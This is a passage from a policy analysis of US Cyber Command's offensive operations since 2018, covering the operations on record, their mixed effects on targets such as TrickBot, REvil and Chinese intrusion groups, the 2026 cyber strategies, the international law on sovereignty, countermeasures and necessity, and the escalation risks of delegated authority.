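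Ukraine is the case that officials cite most often. An American team searched Ukrainian networks in the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That November, *Advance work in Ukraine blunted Russian cyber advantage, US says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that officials credited such preparation with weakening Russia's cyber campaign. The Pentagon's Katie Sutton gave a broader explanation in her April 2026 testimony to the House, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026). She said that better Ukrainian defenses, with support from the United States and private companies, blunted some of the most destructive attacks.

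Critics of the military approach draw a different lesson from the same events. *Understanding and countering cyber threats*, published by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, treats Russia's modest results in Ukraine as a sign that offensive cyber operations can achieve little. Both explanations may be partly right, but neither supports striking adversaries' networks. If the Ukrainians held out because they were well prepared, their success came from defense, and if it was because cyberattacks rarely decide much in a war, American cyberattacks probably have the same limitation.

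Cyber Command has no equivalent role in most American infrastructure. In January 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States Part I Operations* proposed giving it one in wartime. The role would be limited to the industrial control systems of key infrastructure and would start with National Guard units that have hunted for threats in such systems before. The paper also proposed offensive campaigns in response to state-supported intrusions.

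### The operations on record

The table lists the best-documented operations on adversaries' systems since the 2018 delegation. Most details of the first four come from newspaper reports that rely on unnamed officials. For the others, officials have confirmed that Cyber Command took part but have said very little about what it did.

| Date | Target | Reported effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
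| November 2018 | Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online | Lost its internet access | Election day and about a day afterward |
| June 2019 | A database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers | Data wiped | Iran still rebuilding two months later |
| September and October 2020 | TrickBot, a criminal network of over a million hijacked computers | Infected machines lost contact with their controllers | Apparently days |
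| October 2021 | REvil, a ransomware gang | Its extortion site became unreachable | The gang shut down within days |
| June 2025 | Iran, during American strikes on its nuclear sites | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| January 2026 | Venezuela, during the capture of Nicolás Maduro | Possibly power cuts in Caracas | Undisclosed |
| 2026 | Iran, during the American war there | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

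The Washington Post reported in early 2019 that Cyber Command had cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. The company had tried to influence the 2016 presidential election, and the operation was meant to keep it from spreading false claims while officials counted the votes. Trump confirmed the operation in 2020. A Russian news site linked to the company said the attackers had damaged some equipment and erased servers abroad but failed to stop the company's work. Both sides had obvious reasons to describe the operation as they did.

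The TrickBot operation is the one whose workings outsiders could observe. The criminals regularly sent instructions to the computers they had infected, including the address of the server to obey. In September 2020 someone sent a false update that gave the address as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. Computers that accepted the update tried to connect to themselves and stopped receiving the gang's instructions. The security journalist Brian Krebs described the sabotage on October 2, after it had happened twice, and a week later the Post identified Cyber Command as the source. Officials feared that criminals would use TrickBot to lock election offices' computers with ransomware. They told the Post they didn't expect to destroy the network permanently.

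The Post reported that Cyber Command's operation against the REvil gang built on the work of another government, which had broken into the gang's servers in the summer of 2021. In October, the command diverted traffic away from the website the gang used to pressure its victims. One of the gang's leaders realized that somebody else controlled the site, told fellow criminals that he was being hunted, and quit.

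The later cases differ in that cyber forces supported a conventional attack. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, has acknowledged the command's part in the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and in the Venezuelan raid. Trump and others have attributed the blackout in Caracas during the raid to a cyberattack. Otto, summarizing the views of experts who spoke to CyberScoop, writes that cyber operations may have played a part, but that the visible physical attacks could explain the outages by themselves. Sutton, in her testimony, cited Venezuela as the best example of "layering multiple effects" to accomplish a mission without losing an American life. That may well be true of the raid as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the cyber operations contributed.

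### Eight thousand missions

Rudd told a House committee in April 2026 that Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 percent more than in 2024, and expected to exceed that number in 2026. The 2025 total averages about 22 missions a day. According to Nextgov, he did not elaborate on the figures.

The number shows that the command is busy, and it fits earlier accounts of the military conducting very few cyber operations before 2018. It doesn't show how many missions involved breaking into an adversary's network, because Rudd did not say which activities he was counting. Hunt forward missions, the only kind for which he has given a separate figure, would make up about one in 300 if the command counts each as a single mission.

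A count of missions also doesn't measure results. If Cyber Command disables a gang's server in March, then disables the replacement the gang rents in April, the total goes up by two and the gang is still in business. If the first operation had put the gang out of action, the total would have gone up by only one. The 25 percent rise could mean that operators are reaching more targets, that the same targets keep recovering, or merely that more commanders are asking for help. Representative Langevin's request for measures of success other than the number of operations is still reasonable, at least as far as the public is concerned.

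### How soon did the targets recover?

TrickBot was a threat again within weeks. Less than three weeks after the first false update, Microsoft was also attacking the network, using court orders and the help of hosting companies. It reported on October 20 that it had taken down 120 of the 128 servers it had identified. Even so, on October 28, five weeks after Cyber Command's first strike, the FBI and two other agencies warned of an "increased and imminent" threat to American hospitals from criminals who used TrickBot to deliver ransomware. The gang kept TrickBot running, with interruptions, until early 2022.

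If the aim was to get through the election, however, the operation may have been a success. No ransomware attack disrupted the vote on a large scale, and the officials involved had promised only a distraction. The operation against the Internet Research Agency was similar. It took the company offline for a day or two while officials were counting votes, when a short outage mattered more than it would have in July. The operation did not put the company out of business, and by 2020 Facebook was removing new networks of accounts that it linked to people associated with the company.

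The REvil and Iranian operations seem to have done longer-lasting damage. REvil did not fully recover, and Russia arrested several of its members in January 2022. But the gang had already disappeared in July 2021 and returned two months later, so its leaders were evidently nervous before Cyber Command intervened. Officials told The New York Times in August 2019 that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were still trying to recover the lost information and restart some of their systems. A criminal gang can often rent a new server in an afternoon, but a military unit that loses its only good copy of a database has to rebuild it.

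The earlier campaign against the Islamic State shows how hard it can be to tell whether a target recovered. In 2017 the Times reported that the group had restored much of its material or moved it to other servers. Later accounts by participants were far more favorable. Matthew Ferren, then a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, is generally a critic of the doctrine, but his *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* (2026) counts the campaign among the doctrine's "genuine successes", together with the operations against Russian election interference and ransomware groups. However, the Islamic State also lost Mosul and Raqqa, its two largest cities, in 2017, and the loss of offices and many members would have reduced its propaganda even without the cyber campaign.

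### Did hostile activity fall?

Cyber Command's effect on any target is hard to isolate, because others were usually working against it too. Just before the 2018 midterms, Facebook blocked 115 accounts after a tip from American law enforcement. Russia may also have cared less about a midterm than about a presidential election. If the vote passed quietly, Cyber Command can claim some of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

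Ransomware offers the best numbers, because victims often pay in cryptocurrency, and outsiders can trace some of those payments. Chainalysis, a company that traces them, estimates that payments fell from about $980 million in 2021 to under $600 million in 2022. Advocates of persistent engagement could credit the REvil operation, which came just before the fall, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 also split some of the largest gangs, which had both Russian and Ukrainian members. Payments then rose above $1 billion in 2023 and fell by about a third in 2024, the year British and American police broke up LockBit, then the most active gang. Cyber Command had its wider authority throughout, so that authority alone can't explain why payments fell, rose and fell again.

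These figures do not show that the operations failed, since payments might have been much higher without them. A fairer test would compare gangs Cyber Command attacked with similar gangs it left alone, counting how many victims each claimed over the following months, but only the government knows which gangs were attacked.

The theory also predicts that adversaries will learn restraint. A case that seems to count against this emerged in December 2020, when a private security firm discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, whose software many federal agencies used. The Russians had spent months inside those agencies' networks while Cyber Command was protecting the election. Two years of defending forward had not stopped the operation or, apparently, detected it. Fischerkeller and Harknett can fairly answer that this was espionage, which states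 have always tolerated from one another, and that it stayed well below the level of armed conflict.

### China

American officials call China the most active and persistent cyber threat, and its campaigns are the strongest evidence against the larger claims for persistent engagement. The best-known Chinese groups are Volt Typhoon, which has broken into American power, water and transport systems, and Salt Typhoon, which breached American telecommunications companies in 2024. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, calls that breach one of the most severe those companies have suffered. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It must have been inside those networks by early 2019, a few months after the Pentagon adopted defend forward, and it stayed there while the doctrine was supposed to be wearing adversaries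 down.

The Pentagon acknowledges that the problem persists. Sutton's testimony refers to the two groups' "persistence, even after discovery" and to "the undeterred nature" of China's intent. Rudd told the Senate that his command is still countering Chinese efforts to burrow into infrastructure and prepare for an attack in a crisis. Sutton's description supports the part of Fischerkeller and Harknett's argument that says threats do not deter such intrusions. But after more than seven years of constant contact, China does not appear to have accepted any limit on breaking into civilian infrastructure, which counts against the other half of their argument.

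Ferren offers an explanation for why disruption worked better against propagandists and gangs. Operators need a way into a system before they can damage it, and building a suitable tool may take months of intelligence work. Chinese networks are hard to enter because the government filters traffic at the border, imposes security rules on network operators and is replacing foreign technology with its own. Many contractors, universities and companies also support China's hackers, so if the Americans shut down one group's servers, the work moves to another provider. In his view, Cyber Command would tie up scarce operators on "temporary takedowns" while China carried on hacking.

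A domestic operation suggests that he is right about how quickly China rebuilds. The FBI announced in January 2024 that, with a court's permission, it had removed Volt Typhoon's software from hundreds of routers in the United States. By November, security researchers were reporting that the group had begun to rebuild the network. The case also shows a gap in defend forward, because the last machine the intruders used to reach a power company was often a router in an American home or small office, where the military has no general authority to act.

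Supporters of the doctrine can reply that the United States has never really tried it against China. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the United States as one of the most effective offensive cyber powers but also as "self-restrained". If so, the last few years show only that a small number of operations achieved little. The study also describes a huge number of exposed systems and weak defenses at home, which more offensive operations would not fix.

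*The Cyber Gap* (2026), by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, concludes that American operations "have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns but have not meaningfully degraded Beijing's capacity". It still wants the government to prioritize offensive operations against Chinese campaigns, alongside court-authorized takedowns, possible sanctions, and much stronger defenses and federal agencies. On this view, offense makes campaigns harder for China and may disrupt a particular one, but protection has to come mainly from networks that are harder to break into.

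Ferren, Rudd and Sutton all have a stake in this question. Ferren helped write the Biden administration's national cybersecurity strategy, which put more weight on regulating companies, and Rudd and Sutton are defending programs they run. All three agree that the Chinese campaigns continue, but they disagree about whether more operations would change that. China has not yet used its access to cut off anyone's water or power, but this is weak evidence that the operations work. The two countries have not been at war, and China would presumably save such access for a war whether or not Cyber Command had been disrupting its servers.

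### The two strategies of 2026

The Trump administration has responded by asking for more offense. In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, published on March 6, the White House (2026) promises to "dismantle networks, pursue hackers and spies". The first of its six pillars, or groups of goals, concerns adversaries' behavior. *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026), originally a Politico report, quotes the strategy's pledge to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems".

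This is close to what the Pentagon promised in 2018. The tone is similar too. John Bolton presented a new and tougher cyber strategy that September, according to SecurityWeek's *U.S. Takes Off the Gloves in Global Cyber Wars*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. Rudd, however, told the Senate that the strategy "affords additional operational latitude" to cyber forces. He didn't explain what they may now do that they couldn't do before, and the published text doesn't make this clear. The implementation plan may explain it, but much of the plan is classified, according to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* (2026).

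The document has about four pages of substance. Ferren complains in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats That Matter Most* (2026) that the document names none of the four main state adversaries and discusses only cybercrime in any detail. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has described it as a high-level statement of intent, and a government may have good reasons not to publish a list of its enemies. Still, a commander could not learn from it whether to prioritize a ransomware gang or Volt Typhoon.

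The Pentagon's cyber strategy was supposed to answer such questions. Sutton told the House in April that her office was writing one, with an action plan, and Nextgov reported it was due in the summer. On September 2, Defense One reported that three people familiar with the plan expected it early the following week, though two of them warned the date could change. Sutton spoke about her priorities at a defense conference on September 22. Otto's account of the speech doesn't mention a new strategy, which would be strange if the Pentagon had released one two weeks earlier. There is no public confirmation that it has been released since.

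The strategy's contents are known only from previews. Sutton has listed three priorities: combining cyber operations with every other kind of military operation, gaining an advantage over adversaries in cyberspace, and reorganizing the cyber forces. Defense One found a contractor's job advertisement that says the action plan has about nine initiatives and 34 "lines of effort", but doesn't describe them. The strategy is also expected to cover the use of AI throughout the cyber force. The previews don't show whether the Pentagon will keep the phrase "defend forward" or set any measure of success.

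They do suggest a change in what the operations are for. In her September speech, Sutton described cyber operations as more than a "cyber-on-cyber tool" for countering other hackers. She wanted to use them to deny an enemy its data as a conventional fight begins, or to give leaders an option short of a conventional fight. Persistent engagement was a theory about daily competition in peacetime, not about making an air defense network fail on a particular night. A planner who needs that failure may want to leave the network alone until then, because an early disruption would show the enemy where the weakness is.

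Both kinds of work also need the same people. Ferren warned before the March strategy that frequent peacetime disruption would distract the force from preparing for a major war. After the war with Iran began, he worried that supporting combat would leave too few operators to protect infrastructure at home. Rudd told the Senate that his forces meet their readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". The Pentagon has begun an overhaul, called Cyber Command 2.0, of how it recruits and trains these forces. Some of the new organizations the overhaul calls for were still being set up in June 2026.

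## What does international law allow without a fresh decision?

International law does not specify which official must approve a cyber operation. It binds the state as a whole, so the United States is as responsible for what a junior officer does under standing authority as for what the president orders. A standing order is lawful only if the operations it permits are lawful, and that can depend on facts nobody knows until an attack is under way.

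Suppose the server attacking the hospital is in Rotterdam, rented from a Dutch hosting company, and the Dutch government knows nothing about the attack. Cyber Command wants to disable the server without asking anyone there. Its lawyers would start with the facts. Ney's *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, the published version of his March 2020 speech, lists what they ask about a proposed operation: where the target is, what people use the system for, what the operation will do to it, and whether civilians or public services will suffer. At two in the morning, the hospital's technicians could perhaps answer only the question about location.

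### Use of force and armed attack

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another but lets them defend themselves against an armed attack. Pentagon lawyers judge a cyber operation mainly by its physical results, asking whether it causes injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it. Interrupting a rented server falls far short of that standard, but an operation that also stopped a pump or a ventilator might meet it.

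In *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace* (2020), Chesney points out that Ney did not rule out other kinds of force, such as corrupting a country's financial data on a large scale. Chesney thinks the ambiguity is deliberate. Ney also warned that the target state may see an operation differently from the state that carried it out.

This legal threshold also seems to matter within the US government. Chesney quotes a description of NSPM-13 as delegating authority for actions that fall below the use of force, or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic effects. If that description is accurate, it is the closest thing to a public limit on the effects the military may cause under its standing authority.

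The United States could instead respond in self-defense, but only if the ransomware amounted to an armed attack, which would require grave consequences such as the death of patients. Even then, states disagree about whether a group with no government behind it can commit an armed attack in the legal sense. If the gang has only scrambled the hospital's billing records, the United States cannot claim self-defense.

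### Non-intervention

A state can break international law without using force. The rule of non-intervention forbids it to coerce another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or its foreign policy. Tampering with an election result is the standard example.

States have been adding to the list of protected matters. In her 2023 speech *Implementing Integrated Deterrence in the Cyber Domain*, Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, noted that the United Kingdom now includes health care, energy supply and financial markets. The United States said in 2021 that coercive interference with a state's ability to protect its population's health could break the rule.

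Disabling the Rotterdam server would probably not violate the rule against intervention, because it would not force the Dutch government to do anything or give anything up. The rule matters more for judging the attack on the hospital. Suppose a foreign government had launched the ransomware to raise money. Health care is a matter the rule protects, but some states would say the attack is not coercive, because the attackers want a ransom and are not trying to change American health policy. Others think an attack is coercive if it takes away a state's control over something the state is entitled to control.

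Krass was wary of the broader reading because almost any disruptive operation could then count as an unlawful intervention, even if its effects were unintended. Michael Schmitt, editor of the Tallinn Manual, a widely used scholarly restatement of the law on cyber operations, agrees with her in the Lieber Institute's *Reflections on the DoD General Counsel's Cyber Law Address* (2023). He suspects that the broad reading appeals mostly to people who deny that sovereignty is a rule and so need another legal basis for treating hostile operations as unlawful.

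### The split over sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Every government accepts it as a principle, but they disagree about whether it is also a separate rule that a cyber operation can violate without force or coercion. Whether international law allows an operation on the server in Rotterdam depends almost entirely on the answer.

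The British government said in 2018 that international law has no separate rule requiring respect for sovereignty in cyber operations, and its attorney general repeated this in 2022. Schmitt writes that no other NATO member that has directly addressed the issue agrees. France's defense ministry took nearly the opposite view in a September 2019 document, reproduced in *National position of France (2019)* (2019) by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia. France holds that another state can breach its sovereignty by intruding into French systems without authorization or by causing effects on French territory by digital means. The Dutch government also treats respect for sovereignty as an obligation in its own right.

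American officials have stayed between these positions. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that operations on computers in another country are not automatically unlawful, most clearly when they have little or no effect there. He did not say when they might be unlawful. In 2020 Ney moved closer to the British position. He said that the Pentagon did not see enough consistent state practice to conclude that international law "generally prohibits" such operations, and that many governments had stayed silent about publicly known intrusions. But he said only that not all infringements of sovereignty violate the law, which implies that some may.

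Ney compared these operations to espionage, which, in the American view, international law does not forbid in itself. The comparison fits better when an operator only copies the gang's files than when the operator disables the server.

Chesney got the impression that the Pentagon wanted to adopt the British position but had serious doubts about doing so openly. He noted that Ney presumably spoke only for his department, while Egan had spoken for the whole government. In 2021 the United States told the UN that an operation without the host state's consent could, "in certain circumstances", violate international law even if it fell below the thresholds for force and intervention. Schmitt asks what rule such an operation would violate, if not sovereignty. Krass said in 2023 that states "must take into account the sovereignty of other States", which Schmitt reads as nearly an admission that sovereignty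 is a rule. According to INSS (2026), a research institute at the National Defense University, the current general counsel, Earl Matthews, spoke at Cyber Command's 2026 legal conference, but no public text shows a change in the American position.

Many other governments have now published their views. Just Security's *Austria’s Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* counted more than 30 national positions when Austria issued its own. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea added theirs before the last session of a UN working group in 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), delivered at the UN in July, puts the total above 100 states, counting every state covered by the joint positions of the EU and the African Union. The African Union's position is among the strictest, treating any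 unauthorized access by one state to computers on another's territory as unlawful.

These statements do not establish a single rule. Kułaga (2024), in *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, sorts them into three models. The EU, in its statement, lists sovereignty among "principles and rules" without saying which it is. China uses its own terms, and in July 2026 it added "digital sovereignty" to the "cyber sovereignty" it had long promoted, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). Even states that accept sovereignty as a rule disagree on how much an intrusion must do to breach it.

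Still, disabling a working server clearly has an effect on Dutch territory. The Dutch government could well call it a breach of sovereignty, while under the British view there would be no breach to excuse. Going by Ney's speech, the Pentagon's lawyers could probably approve it, though with some discomfort.

### Once a war is on

In a war, many of these questions no longer arise because the law of armed conflict applies. A military may attack the enemy's military targets without showing that each one has just done something wrong, so a commander can hold standing authority over a whole class of them. The commander must still distinguish military targets from civilian ones and avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

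The law of armed conflict imposes its strictest duties only on "attacks", and states have not agreed what effects a cyber operation must have to count as one. Breaking a generator surely counts, but deleting a database may not. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series*, a set of articles on this year's NATO cyber conference, calls this the most stubbornly unresolved question about how that law applies in cyberspace.

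The gap could be a serious problem for delegation. *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* (Bobenrieth and Watts, 2024) argues that future wars will push cyber authority down to small, scattered command posts, because large headquarters will be too easy to find and destroy. A few generalist lawyers would then advise on work that specialists now review. The article opens with a 2017 exercise in which the only lawyer advising a corps operations center was less than a year out of law school. According to the article, official American guidance is "sparse" on operations that fall short of an attack, although such operations make up a large share of wartime cyber activity.

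A gang's ransomware does not start a war, so the law of war does not formally apply in Rotterdam. But Ney said the Pentagon follows its main principles in all military operations as a matter of policy. If the server turned out to be the Rotterdam dentist's hijacked machine, planners would still have to weigh the damage to a civilian practice.

### When is a countermeasure available?

If disabling the server would breach Dutch sovereignty, the United States needs a legal justification. One possible justification is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop its own unlawful act. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures, which exclude any use of force. Krass gave the American understanding of these conditions.

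A state may take countermeasures only in response to another state's wrongful act. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The gang has committed crimes under American and probably Dutch law, but it cannot break the rules on intervention and sovereignty, because those rules bind only states.

The injured state must also be able to attribute the act to the state it is responding to. A criminal gang's attack generally counts as a state's act only if that state directed or controlled it. Encouraging or tolerating criminals, as Rudd describes the Kremlin doing, would often not meet that test.

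Even proof that Moscow ordered the attack would not settle whether the United States may disable the server, because the server is in Rotterdam. The law of countermeasures excuses only breaches of duties owed to the responsible state. The commission accepts that other countries may suffer side effects, as when companies go bankrupt because a government has suspended a trade agreement. But if the measure breaches an obligation to a third country, it remains unlawful toward that country. On the Dutch view of sovereignty, disabling the server would therefore be unlawful toward the Netherlands even if Russia was responsible for the attack.

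A countermeasure must aim to make the responsible state stop or to obtain reparation, not to punish it. In the hospital case, the attack is still running. Schmitt says that if it had ended and nobody expected another, a response would be mere retaliation unless the responsible state still owed reparation. Krass raised the harder case of stolen documents that the thief has already published. No pressure can make them secret again, but a countermeasure might still be available if more leaks are likely.

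Proportionality requires the response to be commensurate with the injury. Interrupting one server in response to the disruption of one hospital would surely be proportionate, but cutting off the entire hosting company probably would not. The United States also considers how much pressure is needed to make the other state stop. Schmitt notes that the commission's text contains no such test, although American lawyers have argued for one since 1977.

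Normally the injured state must first call on the other state to stop. An exception covers urgent steps to protect the injured state's rights, and Krass suggested that it might apply when a warning would ruin the operation. According to Schmitt, every state that has directly addressed such a case agrees. Ney said only that views differ. The exception would matter for a gang's server, because its operators can move to another one soon after they hear of a complaint.

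Finally, the measure should be reversible as far as possible. Blocking the server's connections is easier to undo than wiping its disks. The measure must also end once the wrongful act has ended, so somebody has to keep watching the attack and restore the connections afterward.

International law is also unclear on whether a country may take countermeasures on another's behalf. If the hospital were in Estonia and Cyber Command acted for Estonia, the United States would not be the injured state. François Delerue, a scholar of international law, finds that only six countries, including Estonia, unequivocally support some countermeasures by states that were not injured.

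Ney said that lawyers often cannot establish in time to respond that an act was wrongful and who was responsible, and that countermeasures are then unavailable. Chesney thought this could mean either that the United States holds back in such cases or that it goes ahead because it doesn't think the operation needs a legal excuse. The second reading fits better with Ney's doubts about sovereignty and with the policy of defending forward, which Ney described as consistent with international law.

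The August 2026 memorandum excludes hackers directed by a foreign government, as Stanciuc reported. Those are the groups whose acts the United States could most easily attribute to a state. The memorandum still covers criminal groups, against which a countermeasure is hardest to justify.

### Necessity and the host state's duty

One of the two ways around this is the plea of necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea does not depend on anyone else having done wrong. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* explains that a state can invoke it for action against private groups, even if the action violates the rights of an innocent state. For example, Norway's published position is that if attackers use infrastructure in a third country, the victim state may under certain conditions disrupt the operation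 there, even if doing so infringes that country's territorial sovereignty.

Whether the plea succeeds in Rotterdam depends partly on how serious and how imminent the harm is. Germany counts protecting citizens from serious physical harm as an essential interest, so an attack that has closed the emergency room could qualify. The Dutch say that mere inconvenience is not enough, which probably rules out scrambled billing records. The harm need not have happened yet, but the Dutch require the danger to be imminent and objectively verifiable.

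The requirement that there be no other way is harder to meet. The hospital can disconnect itself from the server, though the encryption may continue on machines already infected. The hosting company may answer its emergency number, and the Dutch police may be able to act within the hour. If any of these would protect the patients in time, the United States cannot invoke necessity to justify disabling the server.

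The action must also not seriously harm an essential interest of the Netherlands. A dentist's appointment system would not be an essential interest, but the plea would fail if the same server dispatched ambulances. A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. Sweden expects necessity to excuse a breach "only rarely", which seems right because so many conditions must hold at once.

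Under the version of due diligence that Schmitt supports, a state must take feasible steps to stop an ongoing cyber operation from its territory if the operation seriously harms another state's rights. If the Dutch government knew about the server on its territory, could shut it down and refused, the refusal would itself be a wrongful act. The United States could then take a countermeasure against the Netherlands, even if no government had any connection with the gang.

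The Dutch government does not know about the server, so it has not breached any duty. Couzigou, a legal scholar, observes that most states cannot detect or fully prevent cyberattacks launched from their territory. To invoke due diligence, the United States would first have to tell the Dutch government about the server and give it a chance to act. The third-party notification that the Pentagon and the State Department argued over would then have a legal purpose as well as a diplomatic one.

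According to Schmitt, the United States, its closest intelligence partners and Israel regard due diligence as a voluntary norm, not a legal obligation. Ignoring a voluntary norm does not give other states a right to take countermeasures. The EU, however, lists due diligence among the principles and rules that states must respect. American lawyers could cite the EU's view against a European host state, but it would be awkward to invoke a duty that their own government rejects.

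### Who pays for a wrong attribution?

Suppose Cyber Command decides that Russian intelligence is behind the ransomware and disables a server in Moscow as a countermeasure. Later it learns that the attackers were ordinary criminals who had copied the Russians' tools. Russia had therefore not committed the wrongful act that would have justified the countermeasure.

According to the International Law Commission, a state that relies on its own assessment does so "at its own risk" and may be responsible for a wrongful act if the assessment is incorrect, even if its belief was honest. In a 1978 arbitration over air services between the United States and France, the tribunal had remarked that each state establishes its own legal situation. The commission rejected a reading of that case that would be more lenient to the acting state. The United States won because France had in fact breached the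 agreement.

Necessity requires less certainty about who caused the harm. Germany and the Netherlands both say that a state may invoke it before the origin of an attack is clear. But mistakes about the danger can still undermine the plea. The Czech Republic would judge the peril by the evidence reasonably available at the time, which gives some protection to an official who acted on sensible but wrong information. This standard does not help an operator who mistakes the target, because disabling a machine that had no part in the attack is not a way of stopping it, let alone the only way.

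The state keeps this risk when it delegates the decision. If an officer misreads an address, the state is still responsible for the result, and it may also be responsible for contractors acting on its behalf. An official who signs a standing order accepts liability for attributions that others will make later, probably under time pressure.

### What can an order settle in advance?

A government can answer some legal questions before an attack. For each condition, the table shows what an order can settle and what somebody must still judge at the time.

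| Condition | What an order can settle | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Staying below the use of force | Approved methods; a ban on physical damage | What else depends on this server |
| Avoiding prohibited intervention | Forbidden targets, such as election systems | Whether the server has such a use |
| Host state's consent | An agreement with the host and its limits | Whether the operation stays within them |
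| A wrongful act attributable to a state | A finding that a state is running a campaign | Whether this server belongs to it |
| The aim of making it stop | A ban on retaliation | Whether the attack is still going on |
| Proportionality | A maximum effect | Whether that effect suits this injury |
| Notice | A demand made early in a long campaign | Whether another warning is needed or would ruin the operation |
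| Reversibility | Methods that operators can undo | When to undo them |
| Necessity | Who decides, and on what evidence | How grave and imminent the danger is, and whether there is another way |

Limits on methods are the easiest to fix in advance, because lawyers can test tools in a laboratory and rule out any that damage hardware. Some of the remaining judgments are also fairly simple. For example, an operator can see whether hostile traffic is still arriving from Rotterdam, and an order can require this check just before the operation.

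Only part of attribution can be decided in advance. Officials can spend months establishing that a government is behind a campaign, and then demand that the government stop it. Section 1642 already requires a similar determination for the four countries it names. But the finding covers the campaign, and a duty officer still has to link a particular server to it. The server may belong to a different group that rents from the same company, or to an uninvolved business such as a dental practice.

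Necessity is the legal basis least suited to a standing order. An order could require operators to call the hosting company and the Dutch police, wait half an hour, and proceed only if patients are in danger. Following those steps would provide good evidence that other options had failed, but it wouldn't prove that none was left, because the drafters may not have thought of the right one. France says that it takes measures of this kind by "discretionary political decision" and not systematically. A government with that policy could delegate the preparations but would still want a senior official to make the decision.

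Consent from the host country provides a stronger legal basis. Ney noted that non-intervention does not prohibit actions a state agrees to, as long as they stay within the limits of its consent. Consent can also remove an objection based on sovereignty. The United States could ask the Netherlands in advance to let it interrupt servers that are attacking hospitals, perhaps on condition that it tells a Dutch duty officer at once and causes no permanent damage. An operator could then act in minutes without having to prove necessity or identify a responsible state. Such agreements seem feasible with close allies, though some would refuse to let a foreign military operate in their networks, as Russia certainly would.

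Without the host state's consent, how much a standing order can lawfully cover depends mostly on which view of sovereignty is correct. Under the British view, the president could authorize Cyber Command to interrupt a whole class of criminal servers abroad, because an operation that involves neither force nor coercion needs no special justification. Under the Dutch view, each interruption of a server in Rotterdam would need its own justification, and necessity would be the only one available when a private gang is behind the attack and the host government doesn't know about it.

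## Do delegated cyber operations cause escalation?

On the public record, no state has answered another state's cyberattack with military force, except in a war that was already under way. Most studies find that people respond less aggressively to cyberattacks than to bombs, and that governments usually answer a small intrusion with another small one or do not respond. But nearly all of this evidence concerns presidents, cabinets and ordinary citizens, in fairly calm periods or hypothetical crises. Hardly any of it concerns commanders who act on standing authority while two nuclear powers are close to war.

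*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) uses a common definition of escalation: an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers significant. So an operation that Cyber Command considers routine can still be an escalation if the target thinks it crossed such a line.

### How a small operation could grow

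The simplest danger is retaliation in kind. If Cyber Command disables a Russian server, Russia might disable an American one, and each side might then do slightly more than before. These exchanges can be slow and can start with a mistake. American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin believed the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of financial records that embarrassed the Kremlin. That belief was part of his reason for interfering in that year's American election. Cyber Command responded to the interference with its 2018 operation against the Internet Research Agency.

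Delegation allows more operations, and each one gives someone a reason to retaliate. Delegation also takes people who might have objected out of the decision. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warn that small groups without outside checks tend to produce narrow plans that escalate in a crisis. But a ceiling on permitted effects can keep each response small. Standing authority lets a commander interrupt a single server when a president with no modest option ready might choose a drastic one.

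The speed gained by delegation may help less than it seems to. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) describes the lag between an operation and the other side's response, which may last months because the target has to notice the operation, work out who did it and decide what to do. By then the Americans may have forgotten the original operation and think the retaliation is unprovoked. Delegation shortens only the time the Americans take to act. A commander who no longer waits for approval could carry out several more operations before learning how the target reacted to the first.

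A cyber conflict could also escalate to conventional or nuclear weapons. An operation might do more damage than its planners intended, as in 2017, when Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, called NotPetya, disrupted companies around the world. Or it might disable an enemy's defenses so effectively that bombing becomes tempting. A cyber commander may have trouble seeing either risk, particularly if the targeted system also serves a purpose the planners don't know about. But a written order can rule out whole classes of target, as in Lin's example of nuclear command systems, before anyone is under pressure to attack them.

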